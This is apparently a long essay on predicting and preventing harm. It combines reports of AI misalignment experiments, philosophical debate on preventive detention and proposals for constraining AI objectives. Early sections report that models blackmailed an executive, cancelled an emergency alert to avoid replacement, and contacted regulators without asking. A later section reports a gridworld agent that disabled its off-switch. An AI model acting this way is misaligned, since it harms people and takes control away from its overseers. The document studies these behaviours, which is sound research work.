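In some experiments, the expected threat is to the model itself. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and most of the models canceled the emergency alert that would have saved him in at least some runs.

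In the main version of the blackmail test, the model faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. The researchers then tested each condition separately. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced only the threat of replacement, and some did when there was only a goal conflict. When neither was present, harmful behaviour almost disappeared. An assigned goal can therefore contribute to the behaviour, but it isn't always necessary.

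The design's most serious weakness is that the researchers deliberately closed off the model's other options. The affair was also one of the few notable facts in the emails, which made it an obvious thing for the model to use. Anthropic acknowledged both problems and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

The models may also have been role-playing an obvious story. In a follow-up test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to state whether it thought the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was being tested. This is evidence against pure role-play, although a model's stated beliefs may not be what drives its choices.

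*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a small replication, reran the published blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios on four newer models, and none carried out the harmful action. Some of the blackmail runs hit a length limit before the model gave a final answer. The researchers think AI companies' training now covers these well-known scenarios, so the refusals are weak evidence of how models would act in unfamiliar ones. Fitoussi's informal tests are less reassuring. One result was summarized as Grok preferring to drag its country into war rather than be switched off.

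The definition of blackmail also affects the results. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) still uses the scenario and counts an answer as blackmail only if the model follows through with a threat or coercion. Telling an employee's boss about the affair to get the employee fired doesn't count on its own. A model could therefore have a blackmail rate of zero and still harm the person who planned to replace it.

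### Agents that report their users

Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model took drastic action on other people's behalf. While working for a drug company, it found signs of falsified trial data and emailed US regulators without asking anyone. It was partly trying to prevent a predicted harm, since unsafe drugs could injure future patients.

The prompt had encouraged this kind of behaviour, which Anthropic reported mainly when the model had access to tools such as email and instructions to act boldly on its values. Anthropic advised users to be careful with such instructions. *SnitchBench* (2025), a test by the software developer Theo Browne, found that other companies' models would also contact the authorities, and that bolder instructions made them more likely to do so.

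Reporting real fraud could save lives, but an agent that sees only part of a company's records will sometimes be wrong. Suppose one in 10,000 tasks involves serious fraud, and an agent reports every case but also one in 1,000 honest users. It would make about ten false accusations for every correct one. An agent that first asks the user for an explanation, or declines to continue, could avoid much of the harm from false accusations. The tests show that some models skip those steps when a prompt encourages initiative, but they don't measure how often models would do so in ordinary work.

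### From simulations to real decisions

Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Payne added that models already advise human strategists, as Claude reportedly did through the Pentagon's Maven system during the war in Iran. The nuclear security researcher Tong Zhao says in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* that major powers use AI in wargames, but that its role in actual military decisions is uncertain.

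None of these experiments tested a complete military system, which would have its own instructions, documents and software, and perhaps a specially trained model. Any of these could make the system more or less aggressive. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system in the form its users will receive. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames with language models should not inform military plans or policy without an auditable case that they are safe. Until such a case exists, Matlin would use them only as stress tests to expose failures.

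Leading prompts make these experiments a poor guide to how often models escalate in general. The experiments better indicate what a model might tell an official who already expects an attack, and who may well describe the situation in similarly urgent terms. Asking again may not help, because the model's answers can vary. In 24 percent of Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An official who wanted support for striking first could keep asking until the model provided it.

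## When is it wrong to harm someone for what they are predicted to do?

Whether a forecast comes from a court tool, an analyst or a language model, someone still has to decide if it justifies harming the person it concerns. To compare the arguments, suppose a model gives a man a 30 percent chance of committing serious violence in the next year, because of his age, patchy work record and friends' convictions. The figure is calibrated, meaning about 30 of every 100 people with this rating do so. The man has done nothing yet. Locking him up would prevent any attack that year.

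One objection to detaining him applies the threshold rule with a realistic estimate of how much detention would harm him. In Stevenson and Mayson's survey, the median respondent rated a month in jail as bad as suffering an aggravated assault. If the man's risk is constant, he has about a 2.9 percent chance of attacking someone in any given month, so the state would have to jail 34 such people for a month to prevent one attack. By that standard, jailing them is worthwhile only if the attack is at least 34 times as bad as an aggravated assault. A killing may well be that bad, so anyone who would refuse to detain him even to prevent a killing needs another argument.

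### What preemption does to the person

In *Predictive Policing and the Ethics of Preemption*, Susser (2021) argues that police can wrong a man by acting on a forecast of what he will do. They may generalize about him unfairly, make harmful assumptions about him, use him as a means to other people's safety, and fail to respect him as an agent.

The complaint about generalizing is that the man is assessed only by his resemblance to past offenders, when he is entitled to be judged as an individual. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replies that judgements which look individual also rest on generalizations, and Susser takes this reply seriously. For instance, a judge who believes an eyewitness relies on a view of how often such witnesses are right. So generalizing alone can't make the detention wrong.

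It may still matter which traits the model uses. Susser cites the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who argues that using race to predict crime is unfair even where the two are correlated, because past discrimination probably helped cause the correlation. Removing race from the data may not solve this, since other traits in the data can act as proxies for race.

Susser has a similar worry about a person's history. People could end up on Chicago's Strategic Subject List partly because they had been victims of crime, and the police then visited some of them to give warnings. Susser argues that such people lose a moral presumption of innocence, which is broader than the legal one that protects defendants in court. The police are allowed to assume things about them that they can't assume about anyone else, and good behaviour doesn't remove the suspicion. The objection is strong in the man's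 case because his rating comes from his age, work record and friends. It would be much weaker if the rating came from threats he had made.

Susser's last two objections form a dilemma. If the police are sure what the man will do, they are treating him as a machine that can't surprise them. If they aren't sure but think the benefits of being right outweigh the harm of being wrong, they are sacrificing his interests to other people's. Police who act on a 30 percent forecast aren't treating him as a machine, since they accept a 70 percent chance that he will do nothing. But the second objection is serious, because if the state detains 100 people like him for a year, about 70 of them lose their freedom although they would have harmed nobody.

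States impose some burdens, such as jury service, on people for the benefit of others. The objection therefore needs an account of which burdens are too great to impose, and Susser doesn't provide one.

### Social workers instead of police

Susser thinks much of the problem lies in who receives the forecast. A police officer's main duty is to the public, so a flagged person looks like a threat. Social workers, counsellors and job placement officers serve the individual, and would see someone who needs help. Susser therefore proposes giving the forecasts to them instead. Among 100 people like the man, about 70 who would not have been violent would then be offered help instead of being needlessly detained.

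Susser acknowledges that this arrangement would have tradeoffs. Social services can also use force, as when child welfare workers remove a child from home, and a referral that describes someone as potentially violent could damage his reputation or reach the police. The proposal is most convincing if the man can refuse the help and the agency can't pass on his score. Even then, he might refuse and later attack someone, so the proposal doesn't settle whether the state may ever use force.

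### Prediction and just punishment

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, in *Against Prediction* (2007), argues that statistical methods have distorted people's idea of just punishment. In a passage Susser quotes, Harcourt writes that "we have come to associate the prediction of future criminality with just punishment". He stresses that society chose this and could instead have aimed to rehabilitate offenders or give them what they deserve.

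If two people commit identical burglaries, a court that punishes according to desert gives them the same sentence, while one that punishes according to risk gives a longer sentence to whoever has the higher risk score. Under a desert-based view, the man in the example should receive no punishment, whether his risk is 30 percent or 90 percent.

Courts predicted who would be dangerous long before they used software. In *Against Prevention?* (2008), Yoav Sapir responds to Harcourt by arguing that his critique applies equally to clinical predictions, in which an expert such as a psychiatrist judges how dangerous someone is, so returning the decision to human experts would not meet Harcourt's objection. Harcourt's alternative is to make more use of random selection. That could work for a brief search or a tax audit, but it would not be an acceptable way to decide whom to jail for a year.

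Governments can reply that preventive detention isn't punishment. Stevenson and Mayson explain that American law classifies it as "regulatory", so the state doesn't have to show that the detainee deserves it. But they argue that if he isn't being punished, officials have no reason to discount his suffering and must give it the same weight as a victim's. They suspect that officials give it less in practice.

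### Would a higher probability be enough?

A 30 percent probability is too low for any court to find that someone probably did something. But many people object to relying on statistics alone even when the probability is very high. The philosopher Lewis Ross describes a standard case in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, while the other prisoner knows nothing of the plan. If prosecutors pick one of the 100 at random, the chance that he is guilty is 99 percent, yet most people would not convict him on that basis.

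In the other case, a bus injures a pedestrian on a route where the Blue Bus Company runs 65 percent of the buses, and nobody knows whose bus it was. Civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely than not, but many people still think Blue shouldn't have to pay. *The Case for Sensitivity* notes that lawyers and scholars widely regard eyewitness testimony as better evidence than market share, even when all else that seems relevant is equal.

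One explanation is that individual evidence is sensitive to the truth. If another company's bus had hit the pedestrian, an eyewitness would probably have said so, but Blue's market share would still have been 65 percent. The man's rating has the same weakness, because his age, work record and friends would be the same today whether or not he was going to attack someone. A written plan or an explicit threat is different, because he would be much less likely to have made one if he had no violent intentions.

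Requiring individual evidence can also preserve a person's incentive to behave well. If courts convicted everyone who was in the prison yard, a prisoner would gain nothing by staying out of the attack. This reason explains the bus case less well, because Blue's drivers could still reduce the number of claims by driving carefully.

Another difficulty is that the man's 30 percent rating depends on which facts the model uses. Suppose 1,000 people have this rating and 300 of them will commit serious violence. Half the group has completed a job training course, and 100 of those 500 will be violent, compared with 200 of the other 500. A model that includes the course would be just as well calibrated, but it would rate the man at 20 or 40 percent, depending on whether he had completed the course, even though nothing about him had changed.

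People who would rely on statistics answer that refusing to do so leads to more mistakes. In 100 accidents like the one with the bus, always blaming Blue would be wrong about 35 times, while never blaming it would be wrong about 65 times. Courts also accept DNA matches, whose strength is partly statistical. People's reluctance to rely on statistics may just be a bias.

Even if the reluctance is justified, these cases concern blame for something that has already happened, and detaining someone to prevent harm doesn't have to involve blame. The problem of statistical evidence is therefore a strong reason not to treat the man as a wrongdoer, but a weaker reason not to restrain him.

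### One violation to prevent five

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) provides a stronger objection to restraining him. Nozick describes a "utilitarian of rights" who tries to minimize the total number of rights violations, weighted by seriousness, and will violate some people's rights to do so. Someone who instead treats rights as side constraints refuses to violate them, even to prevent more violations by others.

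Suppose that detaining a person who has done nothing violates their rights. If the state detains 100 such people, each with a 30% chance of committing an attack, it commits 100 violations to prevent about 30 attacks. A utilitarian of rights, who wants to minimize the total harm from rights violations, will approve if one attack is more than about 3.3 times as bad as one detention. A side constraint against violating rights rules out the policy whatever the ratio.

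Nozick's reason is that people are separate. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and gets the benefit himself. When the state sacrifices one person for others, that person gets no such benefit, and there is no larger "social entity" that both suffers the harm and enjoys the gain.

Nozick also asks why, if violating rights is so terrible, we should forbid one violation that would prevent five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* traces this puzzle to two assumptions: that an act is wrong because of its bad results, and that bad results to different people can be added up. Nozick rejects both assumptions and holds that the duty not to kill isn't a duty to keep the number of killings low.

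The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes the puzzle harder in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021). Five people are each about to murder someone, and a protagonist can stop them only by killing a sixth person. If killing the sixth is wrong, an onlooker should apparently prefer that the protagonist do nothing. Now suppose the protagonist kills the sixth person but fails to stop the murders. This is five deaths worse than if the killing had stopped them. Since doing nothing is supposedly better than the successful killing, it must be more than five deaths better than the failed killing, even though the failed killing leads to only one more death than doing nothing.

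A defender of side constraints can answer that what someone is permitted to do can differ from what an onlooker should hope for. You could be glad that five people survived and still think the protagonist had no right to save them that way. This avoids the contradiction, but it means accepting that morality sometimes forbids the act with the better outcome.

Many people would prefer a limit that holds except in extreme cases. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), Richard Arneson objects that Nozick moves from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of people may explain why a modest gain to others doesn't justify harming someone, but it doesn't show that no gain ever could. Nozick himself leaves open whether people may break side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". But he also warns that a tool you may misuse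 only for a large enough gain is still a tool. A softer constraint would forbid detaining the man to prevent an assault, but might allow it to prevent a massacre.

### When states already act first

Democratic governments already detain people who have done nothing wrong, most clearly in quarantine. Many people quarantined after contact with an infectious disease never fall ill, and their individual risk can be well below 30 percent. Civil commitment lets a state confine someone it considers dangerous, usually only if the person also has a mental disorder. Stevenson and Mayson say it is hard to imagine a government functioning without some kind of preventive detention.

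Nozick suggests that preventive restraint may be legitimate if people are already like mechanisms set in motion, but not if the harm depends on "decisions for wrong" that they have not yet made. The man's case might differ from quarantine because he would have to choose to attack someone, whereas an infection can spread without any such decision. The distinction isn't perfect, since an infected person can often choose to stay at home, but it does explain why quarantine is a poor precedent for jailing a responsible adult.

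Pretrial detention is a closer precedent, because judges already detain responsible adults to prevent crimes they might choose to commit. Mayson (2018) finds no clear moral difference, in *Dangerous Defendants*, between a defendant awaiting trial and an equally dangerous person who isn't facing charges. Ball (2020) explains in *The Peter Parker Problem* that if risk to the public justifies detaining people under arrest, it should also justify detaining equally risky people at large. If detaining the man seems unacceptable, then a 30 percent risk can't by itself justify detaining a defendant either.

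Nozick also argues that the public must compensate anyone it restrains to protect itself. It might have to house detainees in a guarded resort with hotels and recreation, pleasant enough that some people would try to get sent there. If each place cost $100,000 a year, detaining 100 people like the man would cost $10 million, or about $333,000 for each of the 30 attacks prevented. Having to pay this would make it harder for a state to understate the cost of detention in the threshold rule.

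But compensation may not remove the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the state may do anything to people as long as it pays them, their rights protect their welfare but not their choices. Nozick concludes that there is "little, if any, scope for legitimate preventive restraint".

Self-defence is harder for critics of preemption to dismiss, since hardly anyone thinks a victim must wait for the first blow. It also doesn't always require that the person who poses the threat be guilty. In Nozick's example, someone throws an innocent man down a well towards you, and he will crush you when he lands. Nozick asks whether you may destroy him with a ray gun, and says only that the usual ban on harming innocent people may not settle the question.

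*Just Strike* (Huntsman, 2018), a master's thesis by a US Air Force major, sets out when a commander may strike first. The commander must justifiably believe that an unjust aggressor is poised to attack, that this is the last chance to stop the attack, and that striking is part of a proportionate strategy. Huntsman argues that a strike that meets the requirements of just war doesn't wrong the aggressor, who has no right not to be struck.

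The man in the example isn't about to attack anyone, and the police have a year to find out more. Suppose instead that he is standing at his former partner's door with a loaded gun, and the chance that he will fire is still only 30 percent. Many people would now allow her to use force. The danger now comes from his own conduct, and she has no time to investigate. Huntsman's conditions might still forbid her from using force, because a 30 percent chance is weak support for believing that he is about to attack.

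### What both sides can accept

People who reject preventive detention and people who defend it can agree on several conditions that any such detention must meet, though they disagree about whether meeting them is enough:

- **A stated standard.** The law should specify what probability of what harm, over what period, is sufficient, as Stevenson and Mayson urge in The Appeal.
- **Evidence about the individual.** Officials should have something specific to this person, such as exposure to a disease or preparations for an attack.
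- **No milder alternative.** R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* notes that some jurisdictions already require officials to show that no conditions of release would control the risk.
- **Regular review.** Detention should end when the danger does, so officials need to reconsider it as new evidence appears.
- **Full weight for the detainee's losses.** Officials should count the harm to the detainee as they would count the same harm to anyone else, and make up for as much of it as they can.

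The man's rating doesn't meet these conditions. "Serious violence" could mean anything from a broken jaw to a murder, the model relies on his resemblance to other people, and nobody has offered him any help. Officials could offer him counselling or a job placement, and could investigate if he threatened someone, but the 30 percent rating would not justify jailing him.

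## How can the objective itself be constrained?

Officials can apply conditions like these by judgement, but software that optimizes an objective will meet them only if someone writes them into the objective or adds a mechanism that can override it. The earlier screening example is a useful test of proposals for doing this.

In that example, a test flags 5,085 of 100,000 people, including 90 of the 100 who would carry out an attack. Intervening against someone removes 90 percent of the risk they pose. The institution intervenes against everyone flagged because it entered the harm of each intervention as 1 unit instead of 100.

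### Counting the harm to people flagged

The simplest remedy is to enter the right number, which makes the institution leave everyone alone. The estimate can be rough, since even 20 units would lead to the same decision.

This fixes the omission of harm to the people flagged, but only for harms that someone thought to include. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) notes that designers usually adjust an objective by hand to discourage bad behaviour. This is tedious and misses side effects that no designer foresaw.

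Correct costs also set no limit on what the institution may do, because a large enough predicted attack still outweighs them.

### Capping the harm that the system does

Constrained optimization keeps the threat and the harm of fighting it separate. The system chooses the policy π that

minimizes T(π), subject to H(π) ≤ B

T(π) is the expected harm from attacks, H(π) is the harm that the system itself does to the people it acts on, and B is a cap on H(π). A larger predicted attack raises T(π) but doesn't raise B. If B is 10,000 units of harm, the system can carry out 100 interventions that each do 100 units.

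| Objective | People acted on if an attack does 1,000 units of harm | People acted on if an attack does 10 million units |
|---|---|---|
| Cost entered as 1 unit | 5,085 | 100,000 |
| Cost entered as 100 units | 0 | 100,000 |
| Cap of 10,000 units | 100 | 100 |
| Cap of zero | 0 | 0 |

A cap of zero works as a side constraint, since no attack is large enough to justify breaking it.

A cap alone gives a system no reason to stay below it. When an attack does 1,000 units of harm, acting on 100 flagged people prevents about 1.6 attacks, or 1,600 units of harm, but causes 10,000 units. Armies have a similar problem when officers treat a casualty cut-off as an allowance. An institution can avoid this by combining the cap with an objective that correctly counts the harm of acting. It would then act on nobody in the ordinary case and on 100 people when the stakes are extreme.

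The cap also relies on the same cost estimate. If the institution still enters 1 unit per person, a cap of 10,000 units lets it act on 10,000 people.

### "Minimize harm" and "do no harm"

The cap covers only the harm that the system itself does, so it is very different from an instruction to minimize harm in the world. Suppose again that each attack does 10 million units of harm. If the institution leaves everyone alone, the 100 attacks do 1 billion units. If it acts on the whole population, it does 10 million units itself and the 10 remaining attacks do another 100 million, for a total of 110 million. An institution told to minimize harm would therefore act on everyone, while one told to do no harm would act on nobody, even though about nine times as much harm would follow.

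Philosophers call a rule like "do no harm" agent-relative because it restricts each agent's own actions rather than specifying how the world should turn out. Nozick's side constraints have this form. But William D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that such a rule may also apply to an agent's own future acts, which could make the agent dangerous.

Suppose screening software predicts that ten officials will make it detain all 5,085 flagged people next year, 4,995 of them wrongfully. If its rule is to commit as few wrongs as possible over time, it could detain the officials now, because that would be only ten wrongs. If its rule is to reduce its future wrongs without committing any to do so, it couldn't detain the officials, but it might try to manipulate them. A rule that forbids wrongful detention whenever the choice comes up gives it no reason to do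 either.

### Absolute limits when harm is uncertain

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues for training AI systems never to do certain things, no matter how much good they expect from doing them. If a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, that conclusion is much more likely to come from a fault in the system than from a real need to kill them.

The same reasoning applies to mass detention. Suppose detaining a whole population is the right choice in one situation in a million, while one objective in a hundred has a fault that would lead the system to recommend it. A recommendation for mass detention is then about 10,000 times as likely to come from a fault as from a real need.

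Absolute limits are hard to apply to uncertain harms. Almost any act has some chance of hurting someone, so a system that avoided every chance of harm could do almost nothing. The designer could instead forbid only acts whose chance of serious harm exceeds some threshold. But D'Alessandro notes that this gives the system no way to choose between two forbidden acts, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone.

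Barrington proposes multiplying the chance of a violation by its seriousness, then rounding the result. The system picks the act with the smallest rounded violation and uses ordinary expected value to break ties. If it rounds to the nearest hundredth of a death, a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing one person counts as zero, while the same chance of killing 1,000 people counts as one death.

Rounding small risks down to zero creates a new problem when a system takes many of them. Suppose police raid the home of each flagged person, and each raid has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing somebody harmless. The risk from each raid rounds to zero, yet 5,085 raids would kill about five people. Barrington suggests rounding down less as an agent's past risks add up. That requires a running total of those risks, which several copies of the software would have to share.

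The limit also has to cover close substitutes for the forbidden act. In Barrington's example, a ban on killing should not leave a system free to make people so miserable that they kill themselves. A ban on detention alone would still allow the kind of harassment that deputies used in Pasco County.

### Penalizing impact

An impact penalty addresses harms that nobody listed. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proposes one called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent some side goals, which can be random. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could still achieve each side goal afterwards, and how well it could if it did nothing. It loses reward for any difference:

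R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ is the highest total reward the agent expects on side goal i from then on, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has two side goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. Breaking a vase lowers one of them to 4, a change of 6 out of a total of 20. With a penalty weight λ of 0.67, the robot loses 0.2 from a task reward of 1, so it will walk around the vase if the detour lowers its reward by less than that. Random side goals can work because breaking things interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer had in mind.

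Turner tested the method in five gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, bumped into a person, and disabled its own off-switch. The full version of the method avoided all three and passed two tests for strange behaviour that a penalty might cause. In a simpler version, five random side goals were enough for the agent to avoid most of the side effects.

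Turner and colleagues then tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. In a task where new cells appeared at random, an agent with a single side goal earned 111 percent of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 percent of its side effects. In another task, the method removed only about a quarter of the side effects. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

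Krakovna and colleagues' future-tasks method gives the agent a bonus for keeping later tasks possible. For each possible goal, the bonus is proportional to γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed to reach the goal and γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a goal ten steps away contributes 0.90 and an impossible goal contributes nothing.

Rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible works better than rewarding it only for being able to return to its starting point. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and every route made the starting point unreachable. The agent that valued only reversibility therefore had no reason to prefer a safer route, so it took the shortest one and wedged the box in a corner. The future-tasks agent pushed the box somewhere it could still move it.

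### Interfering with other people

A bonus for keeping tasks possible can make an agent interfere with other people. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. Eating the sushi would make any future task involving it impossible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

The remedy is a baseline, which describes what would happen by default. The agent gets credit for a future goal only to the extent that the goal would also be reachable from the baseline. If the agent is N steps from a goal and the baseline is N′ steps from it, the credit is based on γ raised to the larger of N and N′. The sushi would have disappeared by default, so the agent gets no credit for saving it.

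An exact version of this method avoided both interference and side effects in all four environments where Krakovna and colleagues could run it. An approximation that needs less computation still caused about one side effect per attempt in the hardest puzzle, compared with three for an ordinary agent.

There are several possible baselines, and each can cause a different mistake:

- **The starting state.** The agent treats every change as damage, even the movement of a clock's hands. In Turner's test, it stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person.
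- **The world if the agent had never acted.** An agent earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks as it would have done anyway.
- **Doing nothing from this moment on.** An agent opens a door on its way to the shop. The wind will now knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door, but the broken vase has become the default, so it leaves the door open.

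Turner prefers the last baseline, with a simulation of later effects, while Krakovna and colleagues prefer the second because of the door problem. Turner also penalizes gains in the agent's abilities, not just losses. An agent keeps more options open by disabling its off-switch, and the version that penalized only losses disabled it.

In the screening example, an impact penalty would discourage detaining 5,085 people only if the side goals involved those people, such as whether they could get to work on Monday. The baseline matters even more, because if the institution has already locked them up, doing nothing keeps them there and releasing them counts as a large impact. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the default outcome a baseline describes may not be safe or good.

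### Optimizing less hard

Another approach keeps the faulty objective but limits how hard the system pursues it. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that draws plans from a familiar source, such as what human officials would suggest, and ranks them by their score on the objective. It then picks one at random from the top fraction q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original source.

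Suppose one official in 1,000 would suggest acting on everyone the test flags, and the wrongly entered cost puts this plan near the top of the ranking. A system that always takes the highest-scoring plan might choose it every time, while a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth would choose it 1 percent of the time.

Krakovna and colleagues object that a quantilizer will still sometimes pick harmful actions. If it has a 1 percent chance of picking one in each decision, it has a 63 percent chance of picking at least one over 100 independent decisions. The method also offers little protection if the familiar source is bad. If half the officials would suggest mass detention, the top tenth of suggestions could all be mass detention.

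AI companies use related methods when they train language models, either penalizing a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour or stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as limits on how much the system learns about its environment, and note that both also reduce the good the system can do.

Unlike a quantilizer, this penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more likely a plan can become. The system's chance of choosing a plan is proportional to the plan's original chance times e^(λ × score), where λ sets how hard the system optimizes. Suppose λ is 1 and mass detention starts with a 1-in-1,000 chance. If it scores 5 points more than every other plan, its chance rises to 13 percent, and if it scores 10 points more, to 96 percent. A large enough overestimate of the benefits can therefore overcome the penalty.

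### A predictor with a veto

A separate system can check actions before the first system carries them out. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI", which they would train to explain and predict events and not to pursue goals. Used as a guardrail, it would work in three steps:

1. It considers the plausible meanings of a safety rule.
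2. It estimates the chance that a proposed action would break the rule under at least one of them.
3. It blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold.

The rule "do not harm innocent people" could cover only physical injury, or it could also cover loss of liberty. On the second reading, detaining a flagged person has about a 98 percent chance of breaking the rule, so the guardrail would block the detention as long as it rated that reading plausible. This repairs a fault in the objective without anyone having to define harm exactly in advance.

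Under a third reading, attacks that the institution failed to prevent would also count. Releasing people could then break the rule too, so every option might exceed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues suggest that in ambiguous cases the guardrail could point to the safest option or refer the decision to a person.

D'Alessandro argues that any threshold will be arbitrary and sometimes too high or too low. A guardrail that checks one action at a time could also approve all 5,085 dangerous raids, because none is very risky by itself.

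An agent that searches for plans may find harmful ones that the guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that proposes 5,000 different harmful plans has about a 99 percent chance of getting at least one approved. Limiting the number of attempts and treating repeated vetoes as a warning about the agent would both help.

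Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed to show whether a guardrail could make a powerful agent completely safe, especially if the agent hides its goals. In the short term, they suggest adapting existing language models as guardrails, though they admit these models are not perfectly reliable.

### The rules AI companies write

AI companies also put limits into written instructions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks its models to be helpful "while avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". It relies mostly on the models' judgement, but Anthropic's introduction to it, *Claude’s new constitution*, says the company also uses "hard constraints" for high-stakes behaviours "in which Claude should never engage".

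By that description, the firmest rules limit what the model itself does, rather than giving it outcomes to promote. For example, a rule against taking part in an attack wouldn't require the model to stop other people's attacks. Anthropic says that bright-line rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, but that a model may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is organized around a "chain of command", which ranks instructions to determine which ones a model should follow when they conflict. Its "red-line principles" are OpenAI's own commitments. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, one is that the company will never use hidden instructions in products like ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. OpenAI also expects a model to control side effects carefully when it fills in the details of a task,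 which puts the aim of an impact penalty into words.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the spec, calls this approach a "deontological chain of command". It argues that many of OpenAI's examples have obvious answers, and that harder ones would show where the limits are.

Both approaches bear on whether a model should act alone to prevent a predicted harm. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, one of the constitution's core values is being "broadly safe", which means that a model should not undermine appropriate human oversight. A model that evaded its overseers to stop an attack would violate that value, even if it had predicted the attack correctly.

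Some people doubt that such a value would hold under pressure. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution*, a commenter reports the view that Anthropic's approach is riskier than OpenAI's because it gives models long-term goals. A model with such goals might decide to undermine human control for the greater good, despite its hard constraints. A model that only follows instructions has less reason to do that, but it is also less likely to refuse an official who orders it to help detain 5,085 people.

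### Describing what must not happen

David Dalrymple's (davidad's) *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe, plus perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, instead of asking AI to promote everything people value. Dalrymple admits that defining a catastrophe is still hard, but argues that it is easier than defining value and would give people time to work on the rest.

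"Prevent a catastrophe" is a threat-minimizing objective, so Dalrymple adds several limits to it. An agent can almost always make success a little more certain by gaining more power, so its score should stop rising once success reaches a reasonable probability, such as 98 percent. The score should also depend on the agent's actions as well as the result, since otherwise the agent could score well using any means that achieved the result.

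A stopping point would help somewhat in the screening example. If the institution only has to prevent 50 attacks, it can stop after acting on about 3,140 flagged people. But if it has to prevent 95, it will act on all 100,000 people and still miss the target, because its intervention prevents at most 90.

Dalrymple would also penalize the system for moving the world away from its expected course. This creates the sushi problem on a larger scale, because the system could reduce the penalty by controlling people so that they behave as expected. To prevent this, Dalrymple would make the system deeply uncertain about what people would do by default, so that leaving them alone is the best way to keep the penalty low. One commenter asks how this would work in practice, since almost anything a powerful system does will have unpredictable effects on people's lives.

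Another commenter doubts that designers can define catastrophe without first defining value. If AI-generated propaganda left everyone effectively insane, a system would need to tell manipulation from a good argument to recognize this as a catastrophe. Dalrymple replies that the system would be allowed to argue only that its plan meets a specification written by people, but accepts that somebody could still misuse it.

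### Why following moral rules may not be safe

D'Alessandro's main argument is that a powerful AI could follow a respectable moral theory and still be extremely dangerous. Many deontologists, who base morality on duties and not just on results, think the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing benefits. Having a child creates someone who will suffer as well as enjoy life. If harm counts for much more than benefit, having children could be wrong even when most lives are good.

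An AI that accepted this conclusion wouldn't necessarily kill people to stop them having children, since its duties concern its own acts. But it might expect people to use it to create many new lives, for example by having it help them settle other planets. It could then disable those people first to keep itself from doing wrong. It might also persuade people to stop having children.

D'Alessandro thinks adding a rule against this might not be enough, because the system's other duties would still push it towards what the rule forbids. Making harm count for less would weaken the argument against having children, but it would also make the theory more like one that simply seeks the best results. D'Alessandro claims only that plausible moral rules don't guarantee safe AI, and leaves open whether some rules could make AI safe.

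This is a good reason not to give a very capable agent a complete moral theory and trust it to act alone, but it is a much weaker objection to narrow rules for narrow systems. A program that can only recommend whom to detain cannot stop people from having children. If its designers forbid it to recommend detention based on a score alone, it can comply without a theory of harm, and an auditor can check whether it has complied.

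## Do law and human review keep these systems within limits?

The most common limit on these systems is a narrow rule that lets software recommend an action but requires a person to decide. The rule helps only if that person catches more software mistakes than they make themselves.

### A randomized trial in Dane County

Researchers led by Harvard's Access to Justice Lab tested this with the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, they randomly selected half of the county's first hearings after an arrest. The commissioner (the judicial officer in charge) and the lawyers on both sides saw the defendant's scores and a recommendation based on them only in those hearings. In both halves, the commissioner chose between a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing up front, and cash bail.

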